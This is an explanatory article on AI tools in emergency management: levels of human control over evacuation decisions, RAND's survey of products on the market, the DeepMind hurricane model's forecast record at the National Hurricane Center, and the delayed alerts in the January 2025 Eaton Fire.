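# AI-Assisted Planning on Live Emergency Data and the Human Control of It

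## How emergency decisions are made and where AI tools enter

AI-assisted emergency planning uses software to turn information about a fire, flood, storm or accident into a forecast, a proposed action or a draft plan while the emergency is under way. The software works on live data, which arrive during the emergency and go out of date within minutes or hours. Examples include weather readings, traffic speeds, calls from the public, radio reports from crews and the positions of fire engines.

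Two groups with different jobs use AI-assisted planning. In *Can AI Change How We Deal with Disasters?* (2026), a podcast from the US research organisation RAND, the researcher Jessica Jensen explains that first responders save lives at the scene, while emergency managers work behind the scenes on how agencies will cooperate and how to divide resources among them.

Most of the debate about these tools concerns human control. An evacuation order moves people out of their homes and onto the roads, and people can die if it comes late. The law gives particular officials the power to issue it, and software that forecasts, ranks or drafts changes what those officials see and how long they have to think. The decision environment consists of the people, data feeds, software, rules of authority and time pressure, and a fault in any one of these can undermine a decision that looks sound based on the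 others.

### From the first call to the evacuation order

In this invented example, a grass fire is burning on a ridge nine kilometres from a Californian town on a dry afternoon with a rising wind. The sequence of events is typical in the United States, though it varies from county to county.

When a driver sees smoke and dials 911, the call-taker has to work out where the incident is and what kind it is, though the caller may not know the name of the road. Drivers on different roads can also report the same smoke as separate fires. The call-taker enters the details into the computer-aided dispatch system, the software that logs calls and tracks vehicles, and a dispatcher chooses which crew and vehicle to send. Usually a written response plan sets how many engines go to a grass fire on a high-danger day, the software lists the nearest free ones, and the dispatcher accepts or changes the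 list. Dispatchers were already accepting or rejecting a computer's proposals well before anyone sold AI for the purpose.

The officer on the first engine to arrive becomes the incident commander, who is in charge of the response at the scene and issues or requests the main orders. If the fire grows, a more senior officer takes over. The incident commander decides where to put crews, how many more to ask for, and whether the fire threatens homes. Meanwhile the county opens its emergency operations centre, the room from which a city, county or state coordinates agencies and resources. Its staff find buses and shelters, arrange road closures and prepare alerts, but they do not normally command the crews fighting the fire. Ideally, all the responding agencies work from a common operating picture, which is a shared map and log.

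An evacuation decision passes through several people. The incident commander asks to evacuate particular evacuation zones, which are map areas drawn in advance for warnings and orders. In California, the sheriff or local police usually issue the order, and other staff send it to people's phones. Each handover takes time, and anyone involved may be waiting for someone else to act.

The table gives the live data behind each decision. The times in the last column are rough and assume a fast, wind-driven fire.

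| Who | What they decide | Live data they need | How soon it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-taker | Place and type of incident | Caller's account, phone location | Minutes: the caller drives on, the fire moves |
| Dispatcher | Which crews and vehicles go | Crew positions and status, traffic | Seconds to minutes |
| Incident commander | Tactics, reinforcements, whether to ask for an evacuation | Crew reports, the fire's edge, wind | Minutes, or at once if the wind shifts |
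| Emergency operations centre | Shelters, buses, road closures, alerts | Shared map, weather forecast, traffic, shelter space | Minutes for traffic, an hour or more for forecasts |
| Sheriff or police, with the incident commander | Which zones leave, and when | Fire forecast, road conditions, number of people still inside | Minutes once cars are moving |

The feeds also update at very different rates. Trackers on fire engines report every minute or less. US weather satellites photograph the country every five minutes, but many of the automatic weather stations in the hills report once an hour, and aircraft that map the edge of a large fire in infrared often fly only once a night. A shared map can therefore show an engine's current position beside a fire edge from the night before, with both drawn equally sharply.

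A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. The time left for deciding is roughly the distance to the fire divided by its speed, minus the time for the warning to reach people, minus the clearance time, which is the time needed for everyone told to leave an area to get out of it. Suppose the fire on the ridge moves at 3 kilometres an hour. It reaches the town in three hours. If the warning takes half an hour to get round and clearance takes two hours, the officials have half an hour in hand. Now let the wind push the fire to 4 kilometres an hour. It arrives in two and a quarter hours, and the order is already fifteen minutes late. An official who relies on an hour-old wind reading would not know that. (Real fires do not move at a constant speed, and embers can start new ones well ahead of the front, so the true margin is less certain than the sum suggests.)

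### Describing, recommending and acting

AI tools do three jobs along this chain, and much of the confusion about them comes from running the jobs together.

Some tools describe or forecast. They detect smoke in a camera image, estimate where the fire will be at five o'clock, or summarize two hundred radio messages in a page. *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings*, a research review, covers 46 studies of AI at the level of a whole ambulance system, for tasks such as predicting call volume and positioning vehicles in advance.

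Other tools recommend actions, such as evacuating zones 4 and 5 now, sending a particular engine or closing a road. A recommendation has no effect until a person adopts it. Some tools take actions themselves, such as sending the alert, changing the traffic lights or launching a drone.

The idea of combining several live sources into one forecast predates the current wave of products. An early statement of it is *AI (artificial intelligence)-assisted planning within emergency management operations*, a *Journal of Emergency Management* paper with web references dating from September 2021. The paper proposed connecting AI with climate modelling and traffic management, so that one response could draw on information about both the hazard and the roads. Its references include the US government's handbook on traffic detectors and work on tracking hurricanes with satellite-navigation signals. The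 abstract claims that current technology can fit inside existing infrastructure and emergency operations, but it reports no measured gain in warning time or lives saved.

Five years later, the ambition is much the same. On a podcast, Glen Woodbury, another RAND researcher, describes a tool that might combine fire spread, weather, traffic, cameras and public reports during a fast wildfire and flag that the evacuation problem has changed. He says the emergency manager still makes the decision.

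Most AI in this field seems to stop short of acting. In *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, RAND's survey of products on sale, Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026) looked at alerts, protective decisions and evacuation traffic together. They found AI used to detect triggers, model hazards, draft messages, plan routes and analyse traffic. For the most part, fixed rules or people still delivered alerts, issued orders and moved residents.

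Describing a situation is harder to separate from recommending an action. A map that marks a zone in red with "fire arrives 16:40" contains no recommendation, but it leaves an official little choice except to order people out. A summary has a similar effect, because someone who reads it instead of the two hundred original messages doesn't see what the software left out. This matters more as AI assistants enter operations centres. Jensen and colleagues saw some in emergency management platforms, where they summarise status boards, write situation reports and answer questions in ordinary language. The survey describes this as a move from supplying data to supplying "synthesized judgment support". Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2025) also worked with the US Department of Homeland Security on a programme to identify where technology such as AI may benefit future operations centres.

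*AI and crisis leadership*, a paper in the *Journal of Emergency Management*, also divides the process more finely. It describes a crisis leader's decision as a repeating loop of six steps (perceive, orient, predict, decide, operationalise, communicate) and considers what AI might do in it. Because "decide" is only one of the steps, software can leave it to the official and still shape the three before it.

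### Four degrees of human control

What a tool does doesn't determine how much say a person keeps. Suppose the software forecasts that the fire will reach zone 12 within two hours. The county can set up the software in four ways.

With information only, the software shows the forecast and officials decide what to do. Under human approval, the software proposes an evacuation order for zone 12, which goes out only if a person accepts it. Under human veto, the order goes out after, say, five minutes unless a person stops it. With automatic action, the order goes out at once and officials learn of it afterwards.

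Approval and veto can look alike when an attentive officer is at the desk, but they differ when that officer is on the radio for ten minutes. Zone 12 gets no order if the officer must approve it first, but gets one, right or wrong, if the order goes out unless the officer vetoes it. Which failure is worse depends on the hazard. A missed order in front of a fast fire may kill people, while a mistaken one puts thousands of cars on roads that other zones need and makes residents slower to believe the next alert. Earthquake warning on the US West Coast is already automatic because the shaking arrives within seconds, before any official could approve anything. A wildfire usually leaves minutes or hours, so the case for skipping the official is weaker, though still arguable in the worst fires.

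The degree of human control depends on how an agency sets up a program, so one county may use a program only for information while its neighbour lets the same program send messages. Actual practice can also differ from the written rules. An officer who must approve forty proposals in an hour, with the phone ringing, may begin to accept them unread, and the program's proposals then take effect almost automatically, after a short delay.

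One danger is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or overlook what it leaves out, despite other evidence. Suppose the traffic map shows the canyon road as clear, but a deputy radios that smoke has stopped the cars there. The planner hears the message but trusts the map and sends zone 12 down the canyon anyway. It is also automation bias if two callers report seeing a fire east of the highway and nobody follows up because the map shows none there. Psychologists first studied the effect largely in aircraft cockpits, where crews also have instruments, a view through the window and very little time.

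### What is on the market

The RAND survey covers the tools more broadly than any other available source. The Markle Foundation, a US charity, paid for it as part of an initiative to spread AI in emergency management, so the sponsor had a stake in finding the products useful. The survey nonetheless describes their shortcomings bluntly.

Between October 2025 and March 2026, Jensen and colleagues divided emergency management into 45 areas of work: 20 in response, 16 in recovery and nine in preparedness. They then looked for matching products through web searches, company databases, exhibitor lists from trade conferences and expert suggestions. Language models, which are AI systems trained on text that can read reports, answer questions and draft plans, did some of the searching. The search produced 1,892 candidates, and removing duplicates and products outside the scope left 1,179 from 717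 companies. Language models also gathered the details of each product, which people and automated checks then verified.

The team relied almost entirely on public information, much of it from the companies themselves, and did not test how any product performs. The search favoured firms with a strong online presence. The team kept any product with recognisable AI and a logical link to at least one area of work, so nearly half of the total is general business software not designed specifically for emergencies. The figure of 1,179 is best read as a count of products an emergency office could conceivably buy. Nearly three-quarters of the products have documented use at several sites or in many countries, but as Jensen and colleagues point out, this does not show that they work well, or even that emergency services are the ones using them.

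Response accounts for 53 percent of the products, recovery for 36 percent and preparedness for 12 percent. (These shares add up to about 100 even though roughly a fifth of the products serve two phases, so they presumably count links between products and phases, or each product's main phase.) Published research also leans toward response. *From innovation to implementation*, a global review of AI in humanitarian work, placed 27 applications, or 47.4 percent, in the response phase, mainly for situational awareness, damage assessment, and search and rescue. It placed 36.8 percent in preparedness, a far larger share than RAND found, and hardly any in recovery. RAND counted products for sale rather than published applications, and insurers' demand for damage tools may account for some of the gap in recovery.

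More than three-quarters of the products for emergency response serve situational awareness or incident coordination. Woodbury's tool puts fire, weather, traffic and cameras in one place, but Jensen and colleagues found that most situational-awareness products carry only one kind of feed, such as weather, satellite images, social media or sensor readings. Some platforms combine several feeds, and a few exist mainly to connect other systems. With the rest, an office has to buy several products, move data between them and combine the results itself. In the invented fire, somebody at the operations centre would have the wind on one screen and the canyon road on another, and would have to notice that the road was no longer suitable in that wind.

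Coordination between organisations is even less well served. In Aspen Digital's *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (2026), emergency managers most often named warning, planning and operational coordination as critical, but Jensen and colleagues found few products that help several organisations work on the same operation. The handovers between commander, sheriff and operations centre are thus among the parts of the chain least served by the market. Most practitioners in *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a Virginia Tech case study, also remained cautious about trusting AI.

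About one in five products is an add-on that cannot function without a base product, so an office may have to buy both. Company marketing does not always make this obvious. Sixty-two percent of products need technical work to connect them to the systems an office already has, and 44 percent need staff, or the office's own sensors and cameras, to keep supplying data. During a fire, the staff who would enter updates are also answering the phones. Jensen and colleagues note that the work of supplying data grows with use and is unlikely to ease when the product matters most.

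Seventy-eight percent of the products need a continuous internet connection and stop working if it drops. Another 11 percent can tolerate short interruptions, and only 10 percent work fully offline. Fires burn through cables and cut power to phone masts, so a tool meant for the response phase may fail during it. A working local network does not remove the risk, since most of these products run on the company's own servers, which may themselves be down, overloaded or inside the disaster area. Jensen and colleagues advise buyers to ask what happens if the connection fails for ten minutes, and what happens if it fails for a day. Buyers might also need to ask when technical help is available, since 68 percent of the companies do not publicly advertise round-the-clock support.

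These connectivity figures are less certain than they look, because the team inferred some of them from public material without confirmation from the companies. Still, the practical advice would change only if the online-only share were badly wrong. An operations centre that relies on such a tool needs a way to work without it, with paper maps and radios if necessary, and staff who still know how to use them. Connection loss also matters when choosing between approval and veto. Under a veto system, if the operations centre loses its connection while the company's servers keep running elsewhere, the order will go out and nobody will be able to stop it.

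General-purpose language models are cheap, need little or no technical setup for basic use and can draft almost anything. Jensen says on the podcast that emergency managers are experimenting with them as far as their organisations allow, though she calls the evidence for this anecdotal. Without a connection to an agency's systems, however, a model has no reliable access to current wind conditions, road closures or crew positions, and it can invent details that read as fluently as true ones. Jensen and colleagues conclude that no one yet knows how well such models suit emergency management tasks, and they ask funders to pay for research on this.

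## Hurricane forecasting with AI at the US National Hurricane Center

Officials usually have days to act before a hurricane, compared with hours for a wildfire, and hurricane forecasts are unusually well documented. The National Hurricane Center in Miami forecasts tropical storms in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific for the US government, and after each season it compares its forecasts with what the storms did. Its forecasters began using a new generation of AI models during live storms in 2025. Two seasons of results now show how well the models and the people using them performed, and how large the gap in performance was.

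The Center uses AI models only for information. A forecaster reads their output, can ignore it, and writes the official forecast after weighing several models. The Center issues that forecast under its own name. State and local officials, not the Center, order evacuations, based on the official forecast and their own clearance times.

### Learned models and physical models

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes, starts from the latest measurements and solves the equations that govern air, heat and moisture. It advances the forecast a few minutes at a time, repeating the calculation for millions of boxes at each step. The main American model of this kind, the Global Forecast System or GFS, needs a supercomputer and several hours to produce one forecast.

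A learned weather model starts from a similar snapshot of the atmosphere but does not solve those equations. Engineers train it on decades of past weather, adjusting its internal numbers until its output for one state of the atmosphere is close to the state that followed. According to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), most of these models learn from "reanalysis" datasets, which reconstruct the world's past weather from all available observations. To make a forecast, the model predicts the next state, typically six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next one.

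This is why learned models run so fast. The heavy computing happens once, during training, and each forecast afterwards takes a few dozen large steps in place of thousands of small ones. The model that matters most at the Center comes from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and it produces a 15-day forecast in under a minute on one of Google's own chips, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026). The US weather agency NOAA, to which the Center belongs, estimates that the AI version of its global model uses 0.3 percent of the computing of the physical version, a figure that the meteorologist Michael Lowry gives in Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). (None of these is a language model. The chatbot behind an inaccurate graphic during Hurricane Isaias in October 2026 was a different kind of system.)

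AI models trained only on reanalysis data tend to predict hurricanes that are too weak, because the data are coarse and blur a storm's small, violent core. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had this problem with its AI model in 2025. The model predicted storm paths better than the Centre's physical model, which is one of the world's leading ones, but Lowry reports that its intensity forecasts were no better than a simple statistical baseline. In August 2026 the Centre introduced a correction that cut the intensity error to about a third of its previous size when its developers applied it to the 2025 storms. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) cautions that the correction so far applies only to the single forecast, not to the ensembles that forecasters prefer.

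Google DeepMind avoided the problem by also training its model on the recorded positions and winds of nearly 5,000 past storms. The model's grid points are 28 kilometres apart, which most meteorologists would have thought too coarse for predicting a hurricane's strength. The company calls the reason for the model's success an open research question, which makes forecasters uncomfortable. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy admits that he does not know why the model gets the right answer, and Lowry complains of not knowing why it is sometimes wrong.

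Speed also makes large ensembles practical. An ensemble is a set of forecasts of the same storm, each with small variations. Freedman (2025), in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, explains that the spread among them helps forecasters judge how much to trust the result. If the storm passes over a particular town in 12 of 50 runs, the estimated chance is 24 percent. The DeepMind model ran 50 forecasts at a time in 2025 and up to 1,000 in 2026. If a storm has a 1 percent chance of turning sharply towards a city, and the runs sample the possibilities fairly, about ten runs in a set of 1,000 will show the turn, while a set of 50 will miss it about 60 percent of the time.

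The Center's published figures for the DeepMind model use the average of the ensemble, which hides some of the disagreement among the runs. When half the runs turn left and half turn right, the average track goes down the middle, where perhaps no run went. Hurricane Imelda posed that kind of problem in September 2025. The Center's senior specialist Brad Reinhart recalls that the long-range models split into two groups (Reinhart, in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*), and the early official forecasts brought the storm closer to the south-eastern United States than it came.

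### From many models to one official forecast

The Center issues a forecast every six hours. According to *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), a cycle that begins at 12:00 universal time ends with an official forecast at 15:00. The GFS run that starts from the 12:00 data arrives at about 16:00, an hour too late. Forecasters therefore shift the 06:00 run so that its predicted position and strength for 12:00 match the storm's real ones. A learned model shortens the calculation but does not remove every delay. The DeepMind model takes its starting snapshot from the European Centre, so it presumably has to wait for that, and Cangialosi and colleagues note that some AI models did not reach forecasters reliably on time in 2025.

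The forecaster then has a dozen or more predicted tracks. The simplest way to combine them is to average them, which lets errors in opposite directions cancel. If one model puts the storm 40 miles too far west and another puts it 30 miles too far east, their average is 5 miles too far west. More complex blends correct each model's usual errors and give more weight to models with a good record. The best known at the Center is the Corrected Consensus Approach, or HCCA. Hogsett points out that learned models make different errors from physical ones, which is part of why they are useful in a blend. The Center added the DeepMind model to some of its blends in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

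In the last step, the specialist on duty looks at the models, the blends, the latest satellite images and any measurements from aircraft inside the storm, and judges which guidance fits this storm best. The official forecast then gives the position of the centre and the maximum wind at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. Forecasters also publish a written discussion of their reasoning. KIOS's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025) reports that many of the 2025 discussions referred to the DeepMind model, so readers could see when it had influenced the forecast.

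### How the Center measures skill

A track error is the distance between the forecast position and the position that the Center settles on after the storm. Errors alone are a poor guide to performance, because some storms are much easier to forecast than others. The Center therefore also calculates skill against a deliberately simple baseline:

skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

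For track forecasts, the baseline is CLIPER5, a statistical model that uses the storm's current motion and how past storms moved, but no data on the present state of the atmosphere. In the Atlantic in 2025, the average baseline error five days ahead was 438.5 nautical miles (a nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres), and the average error of the official forecast was 162.0. The skill was therefore 100 × (438.5 − 162.0) / 438.5, or about 63 percent. Skill is zero when the forecast's error equals the baseline's, and negative when it is larger.

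Skill can improve even when error grows. For forecasts of wind strength five days ahead in the Atlantic, the average official error rose from 13.6 knots in 2020–2024 to 20.4 knots in 2025. The error of the equivalent baseline rose more, from 19.9 to 37.8 knots, because the storms of 2025 were exceptionally hard to predict. Skill therefore increased from 32 to 46 percent.

### The 2025 results

The Center issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, compared with a long-term average of about 325. The mean official track error ranged from 20 nautical miles for 12-hour forecasts to 162 for 120-hour forecasts. It was smaller than the previous five-year average at every interval but broke no records.

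Cangialosi and colleagues compare the official forecast with the models only on occasions when all of them were available. This excludes the first two storms of the season, which came before the DeepMind model was in use, so the official errors in this table differ slightly from those for the full season. All errors are in nautical miles.

| Hours ahead | Official forecast | DeepMind model | HCCA blend | GFS | Forecasts compared |
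|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 20.5 | 26.8 | 193 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 31.3 | 46.0 | 170 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 52.5 | 78.9 | 135 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 87.4 | 128.6 | 103 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 118.4 | 221.3 | 78 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 162.4 | 362.3 | 59 |

Cangialosi and colleagues describe the DeepMind model as slightly better than the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours. That seems an understatement, because the model's error was 15 to 18 percent smaller between 24 and 72 hours, a difference of about 28 kilometres at 72 hours. At four days the two were almost equally accurate, and at five days the official forecast was a little better.

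The pattern in the eastern Pacific was different. The official forecast and the model were nearly equal there for the first day and a half, but the model was more accurate after that. At four days its average track error was 57 nautical miles, compared with 78 for the official forecast, and at five days it was 87 compared with 112. The model had this advantage even though the official forecasts that season had the smallest track errors on record for the basin from one to five days ahead.

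The samples are small. The 59 five-day forecasts in the Atlantic come from a handful of storms, and successive forecasts of the same storm share many errors, so they amount to fewer than 59 independent tests. The advantage appeared at two to three days in the Atlantic and at four to five days in the Pacific, but that pattern might well be the other way around in another year. The model was at least as good as the forecasters on track in both oceans, so that result is less likely to be due to chance.

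The forecasters remained competitive with the model on wind strength. In the Atlantic, the official forecast had a smaller error at 12 hours (6.1 knots against 7.1) and at five days, while the model was ahead by less than a knot from 36 to 60 hours. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast beat the model at every interval. The Center's Atlantic table shows the model ahead at three of eight intervals, although Lowry wrote in Local 10 that it beat the official intensity forecast at most intervals in 2025.

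### Rapid intensification and Hurricane Melissa

The most dangerous forecast errors come when a storm strengthens suddenly. Forecasters call it rapid intensification when the maximum wind rises by at least 30 knots, or about 35 miles an hour, within 24 hours. A tropical storm offshore in the evening can become a major hurricane by morning, leaving too little time to evacuate low-lying areas. In June 2025, shortly before the Center began using the AI models, the official forecasts underestimated how much Hurricane Erick would strengthen before landfall in southern Mexico.

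The Atlantic had 23 episodes of rapid intensification in 2025, and they made up about a tenth of all the forecasts. They are the main reason the official intensity errors were so large that year. The Center scores forecasts of such episodes by dividing the number of correct warnings by the sum of correct warnings, misses and false alarms. For example, ten correct warnings, six misses and four false alarms give a score of 10/20, or 0.5. A forecaster cannot raise the score by predicting rapid intensification every time, because false alarms lower it.

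By this measure, the official forecasts for 2023–2025 did better than the models that forecasters had at the time. Two of those seasons came before the DeepMind model arrived, so the result is little evidence about that model. Lowry also reports a separate analysis by Mark DeMaria, which found that the DeepMind ensemble was the best available tool for predicting rapid intensification two to three days ahead in 2025 but did poorly at shorter range.

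Melissa, in October 2025, is the storm that made the model's name. It reached Jamaica on 28 October with winds of 160 knots, as strong as any Atlantic hurricane on record at landfall. A week earlier the models had disagreed about where it would go. Google DeepMind's *AI breakthrough* (2026) reports that its model predicted a Category 5 landfall in Jamaica five days ahead with 80 percent confidence, rising to nearly 100 percent three days ahead. (Category 5, the top of the scale, begins at 137 knots.)

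The official forecast was more cautious than the model's. Five days before landfall, when Melissa was still a weak tropical storm of 40 knots, it predicted a Category 4 hurricane of 125 knots over western Jamaica. The Center first forecast a Category 5 landfall nearly three days ahead. Judging only by those dates, an official who followed the model would have had about two more days' notice of the highest category. But a forecast of 125 knots already justified evacuating the coast, and Reinhart's figures for the whole storm show that the official intensity forecasts had smaller errors than any of the models at lead times of up to four days. The forecasters were also relying on the model by then. They wrote at the time that it had increased their confidence, and they had spent months checking it on earlier storms.

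Melissa still killed 45 people in Jamaica and 43 in Haiti, by the Center's preliminary count. Nobody seems to have estimated how many more would have died with a worse forecast. Hogsett and Google DeepMind both warned against judging the model by one storm, and the GFS did so badly on Melissa that every other forecast looks good by comparison.

An independent study gives a broader view of the model's weakness in forecasting storm strength. Several of the specialists who verify the Center's forecasts, including Cangialosi and Martinez, also co-authored the Google DeepMind paper on the model. An outside check is therefore useful, although measuring an error leaves little room for favouritism. *AIの台風予報は、どこまで頼りになるか* (中村, 2026) describes the study, in which Brian Tang's team at the University at Albany compared the model's forecasts with storms around the world from June 2022 to May 2026. The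 model's average wind-speed error at one to five days ahead was smaller than that of NOAA's hurricane model.

Tang's team also found that the model tended to predict storms that were too weak, more so the further ahead it forecast. It underestimated rapid intensification, and actual wind speeds fell outside its predicted range more often than they should have. The study used an older version, so the current one may have improved. If it has not, running 1,000 forecasts instead of 50 will not correct the problem, because all of them draw on the same narrow range. This matters for evacuations because Google and NOAA are experimenting with using the large ensemble to calculate the chance of damaging winds at particular places. A county that acts at a 20 percent chance of hurricane-force winds would act too late if the ensemble still showed 12 percent when the true chance passed 20.

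### The 2026 season

The model extended its lead in track forecasting in 2026. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, compiled preliminary figures for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific combined. Through 6 September, the model's track forecasts were more accurate than the official ones, by as much as 30 percent at five days. Its forecasts of storm strength were only about as accurate as the official ones, and the HCCA blend was more accurate than both.

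Hurricane Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, on 9 October. The physical models had first pointed towards Louisiana or Mississippi. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that the American and European physical ensembles put the landfall too far west and at least a day too late, while the DeepMind model predicted the timing to within a few hours three days in advance. A one-day error in arrival time can do as much damage as an error in place, because most of the clearance time is gone before anyone notices. The analysis comes from HurriLab, which Hogsett founded in June after leaving the Center. He had led the adoption of AI models there, so he knows the subject well but is hardly a neutral judge of it.

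By mid-October the model was still ahead of the official track forecast for the season, according to Franklin's preliminary numbers. The full-year figures will be based mostly on Pacific storms. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) lists ten named storms in the Atlantic, of which only Isaias became a hurricane, and WFTV's *NOAA report shows 2026 hurricane season shattered records* (2026) lists 20 named storms in the eastern Pacific and eight tropical cyclones in the central Pacific. A 30 percent lead in five-day forecasts across all three regions is therefore weaker evidence of the model's accuracy for Florida than it seems. The Center's own assessment will come in its verification report, which normally appears in the spring (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin (2025), in *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview*).

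### Accuracy and consistency

Hurricane Lowell, which brushed the western Hawaiian islands of Kauaʻi and Niʻihau in early September 2026, showed why the most accurate forecast may not be the easiest to use. In the last three days its track shifted well to the east, which suddenly put those islands at risk of a direct hit. The DeepMind model had the smallest average track error of any forecast, including the official one. But its predicted track jumped back and forth between runs before it settled, while the official forecast moved steadily east. Franklin judged that the official forecast had reached the right track sooner and with steadier timing. A model's average error over the whole storm can be low even when its predicted track varies widely between runs.

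Evacuation planners have good reason to want forecasts that change little from one to the next. If a coastal county needs 36 hours to clear its low-lying zones and expects damaging winds in 54 hours, its officials have 18 hours to decide whether to evacuate, enough time for three more forecasts. If the first shows the storm hitting the county, the second shows it missing and the third shows it hitting again, officials can either order, cancel and reorder an evacuation or wait for the forecast to settle while the spare hours run out. By then, hospitals may have started moving patients, and residents who turned back halfway inland may not set out again.

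Forecasters therefore change the official forecast gradually. This reduces error when the models are shifting at random, but forecasters accept that it loses some accuracy when the models have picked up a real change early. As a simplified example, suppose the models shift the predicted landfall by 80 nautical miles in one cycle, and the forecaster moves the official forecast half of the remaining distance each cycle. If the shift is real, the official forecast is off by 40 miles at first, 20 miles six hours later and 10 miles after twelve hours. If the models shift back in the next cycle, the official forecast has moved 40 miles in the wrong direction, compared with 80 for the models.

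The DeepMind model may change this tradeoff between caution and accuracy. Dan Brown, the Center's operations chief, told AFP that AI models seem good at quickly picking up shifts in complex steering winds, but he warned that individual models can "wildly flip" from cycle to cycle. If the DeepMind model's jumps prove correct more often than those of older models, forecasters who habitually discount them will lose more accuracy than they used to. This could partly explain why the official track forecast is less accurate than the model's, though the Center's figures do not separate the error due to caution from the error due to blending in weaker models.

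### The case for a human forecaster

In his interview, Hogsett urged people to focus on the official forecast because it "is the most skillful and consistent, surpassing any individual model forecast". For track forecasts, this seems inconsistent with the Center's own 2025 tables, where the DeepMind model beat the official forecast at most intervals in both oceans. The claim is better supported over 2023–2025, when the official forecast matched the best blends and beat every individual model in the Atlantic comparison. But that comparison leaves out the DeepMind model, which ran for only one of the three seasons.

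Cangialosi and colleagues show that for 2023–2025 the official forecast changed less from cycle to cycle than the GFS, the European and British models and two of the main blends, but their chart does not include the DeepMind model. The direct evidence that the official forecast is steadier than the best AI model comes mainly from one storm, Lowell. Even if the official forecast is steadier, a simple formula could smooth out much of the model's jumping by averaging its last two or three runs, without a forecaster. The Center has not published a test of the official forecast against a smoothed version of the model, which would measure the value of the human contribution better than the existing comparisons do.

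The comparison is also not between independent forecasts, because the forecasters could see the DeepMind model's output in 2025 and could have matched it closely by copying it. Where they did worse than the model, their changes and the other models they consulted made the forecast worse on average. Researchers have studied the same problem in controlled experiments on people working with AI more generally.

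The forecasters have a better case on storm intensity. In 2025, their average error at 12 hours ahead was about 14 percent smaller than the model's in both oceans. Live aircraft and satellite data may explain some of that advantage, since, as Brown told AFP, an algorithm does not use those data to work out the storm's current structure. The data are unlikely to explain all of it, because the advantage in the eastern Pacific was larger at 60 hours, about 21 percent, when the latest observations should matter less. Tang points out that forecasters who know the model tends to underestimate intensity can allow for it, which may also help. But a statistical correction can do the same, and the HCCA blend, which corrects such errors automatically, had the best intensity record in 2026 up to early September.

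Depending on one model is also dangerous. In 2025 the GFS, which forecasters had used for decades, had its worst hurricane season in more than 20 years, largely because of Melissa. Forecasters who had several other models and the authority to disregard the GFS still issued good forecasts. Nobody yet knows what a comparable failure of the DeepMind model would look like, and two good seasons are a short record for storms that a given stretch of coast may see once in a generation. The learned models also depend on the physical ones for their training data and for the estimate of current conditions from which each forecast starts.

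Tables of forecast errors don't show some of the work forecasters do. During Humberto and Imelda in 2025, the Center sent its research jet around both storms on a single flight for the first time, to collect more measurements for the models. Track forecasts are more accurate when US coastal warnings are in force, and Cangialosi and colleagues attribute this to the extra observations, including those from aircraft. People decide where those aircraft go, and the measurements help every model, including the learned ones.

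The evidence so far supports keeping a forecaster in charge of the official forecast, but with less freedom to depart from the DeepMind model on track than on strength. A specialist who moves the track well away from the model's now needs a reason specific to the storm, such as an aircraft report that the model did not have. The Center took a step in this direction in 2026 by adding the model to its blends, though Franklin's preliminary figures suggest that the gap on track had not closed by October.

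## Delayed evacuation orders in the Los Angeles fires of January 2025

On the night of 7 January 2025, officials in Los Angeles County had to order wildfire evacuations without knowing exactly where the fire was. The Palisades Fire was already burning near the coast when the Eaton Fire started that evening at the foot of the San Gabriel Mountains, next to Altadena. The two fires killed 31 people and destroyed more than 16,000 structures.

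LAist reports that nineteen people died in the Eaton Fire, all but one of them west of Lake Avenue, which runs north to south through Altadena. Neighbourhoods east of the avenue received several alerts during the evening, while those to the west received no evacuation order until 3:25 a.m.

The county's Board of Supervisors hired a consulting firm, McChrystal Group, to review the alerts and evacuations. The firm interviewed 147 people and held six community listening sessions, according to Los Angeles County's *LA County Releases After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies*. It delivered a 133-page report in September 2025. The county wanted lessons and did not ask the firm to assign blame. The review concentrated on the county's fire department, sheriff's department and Office of Emergency Management, so it is a better guide to the Eaton Fire than to the Palisades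 Fire, where the Los Angeles city police managed the first evacuations.

### How an order reached a phone

California officials use two main evacuation messages. An evacuation warning tells people to get ready to leave, and tells anyone who needs extra time to leave immediately. An evacuation order tells everyone to leave immediately.

The county sends both with two products from the company Genasys. One holds the map of evacuation zones, so that firefighters and deputies can refer to an area by the same name, and the other sends the messages. Before the county had zones, its staff drew each alert area by hand and moved files between several systems. Los Angeles County (2025) described this method as slow and prone to error in a letter to Congressman Robert Garcia.

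The letter also describes how an evacuation order is issued. Crews in the field who see the danger find the zone on the map and propose evacuating it to the incident commander. In a large fire, officers from several agencies share the commander's job as a "unified command" and decide which zones to evacuate. They tell an employee of the Office of Emergency Management stationed with them at the command post, who contacts a colleague at the emergency operations centre. The colleague selects the zones in the software and sends the message, which passes through a federal gateway to the mobile networks and then to phones in the area.

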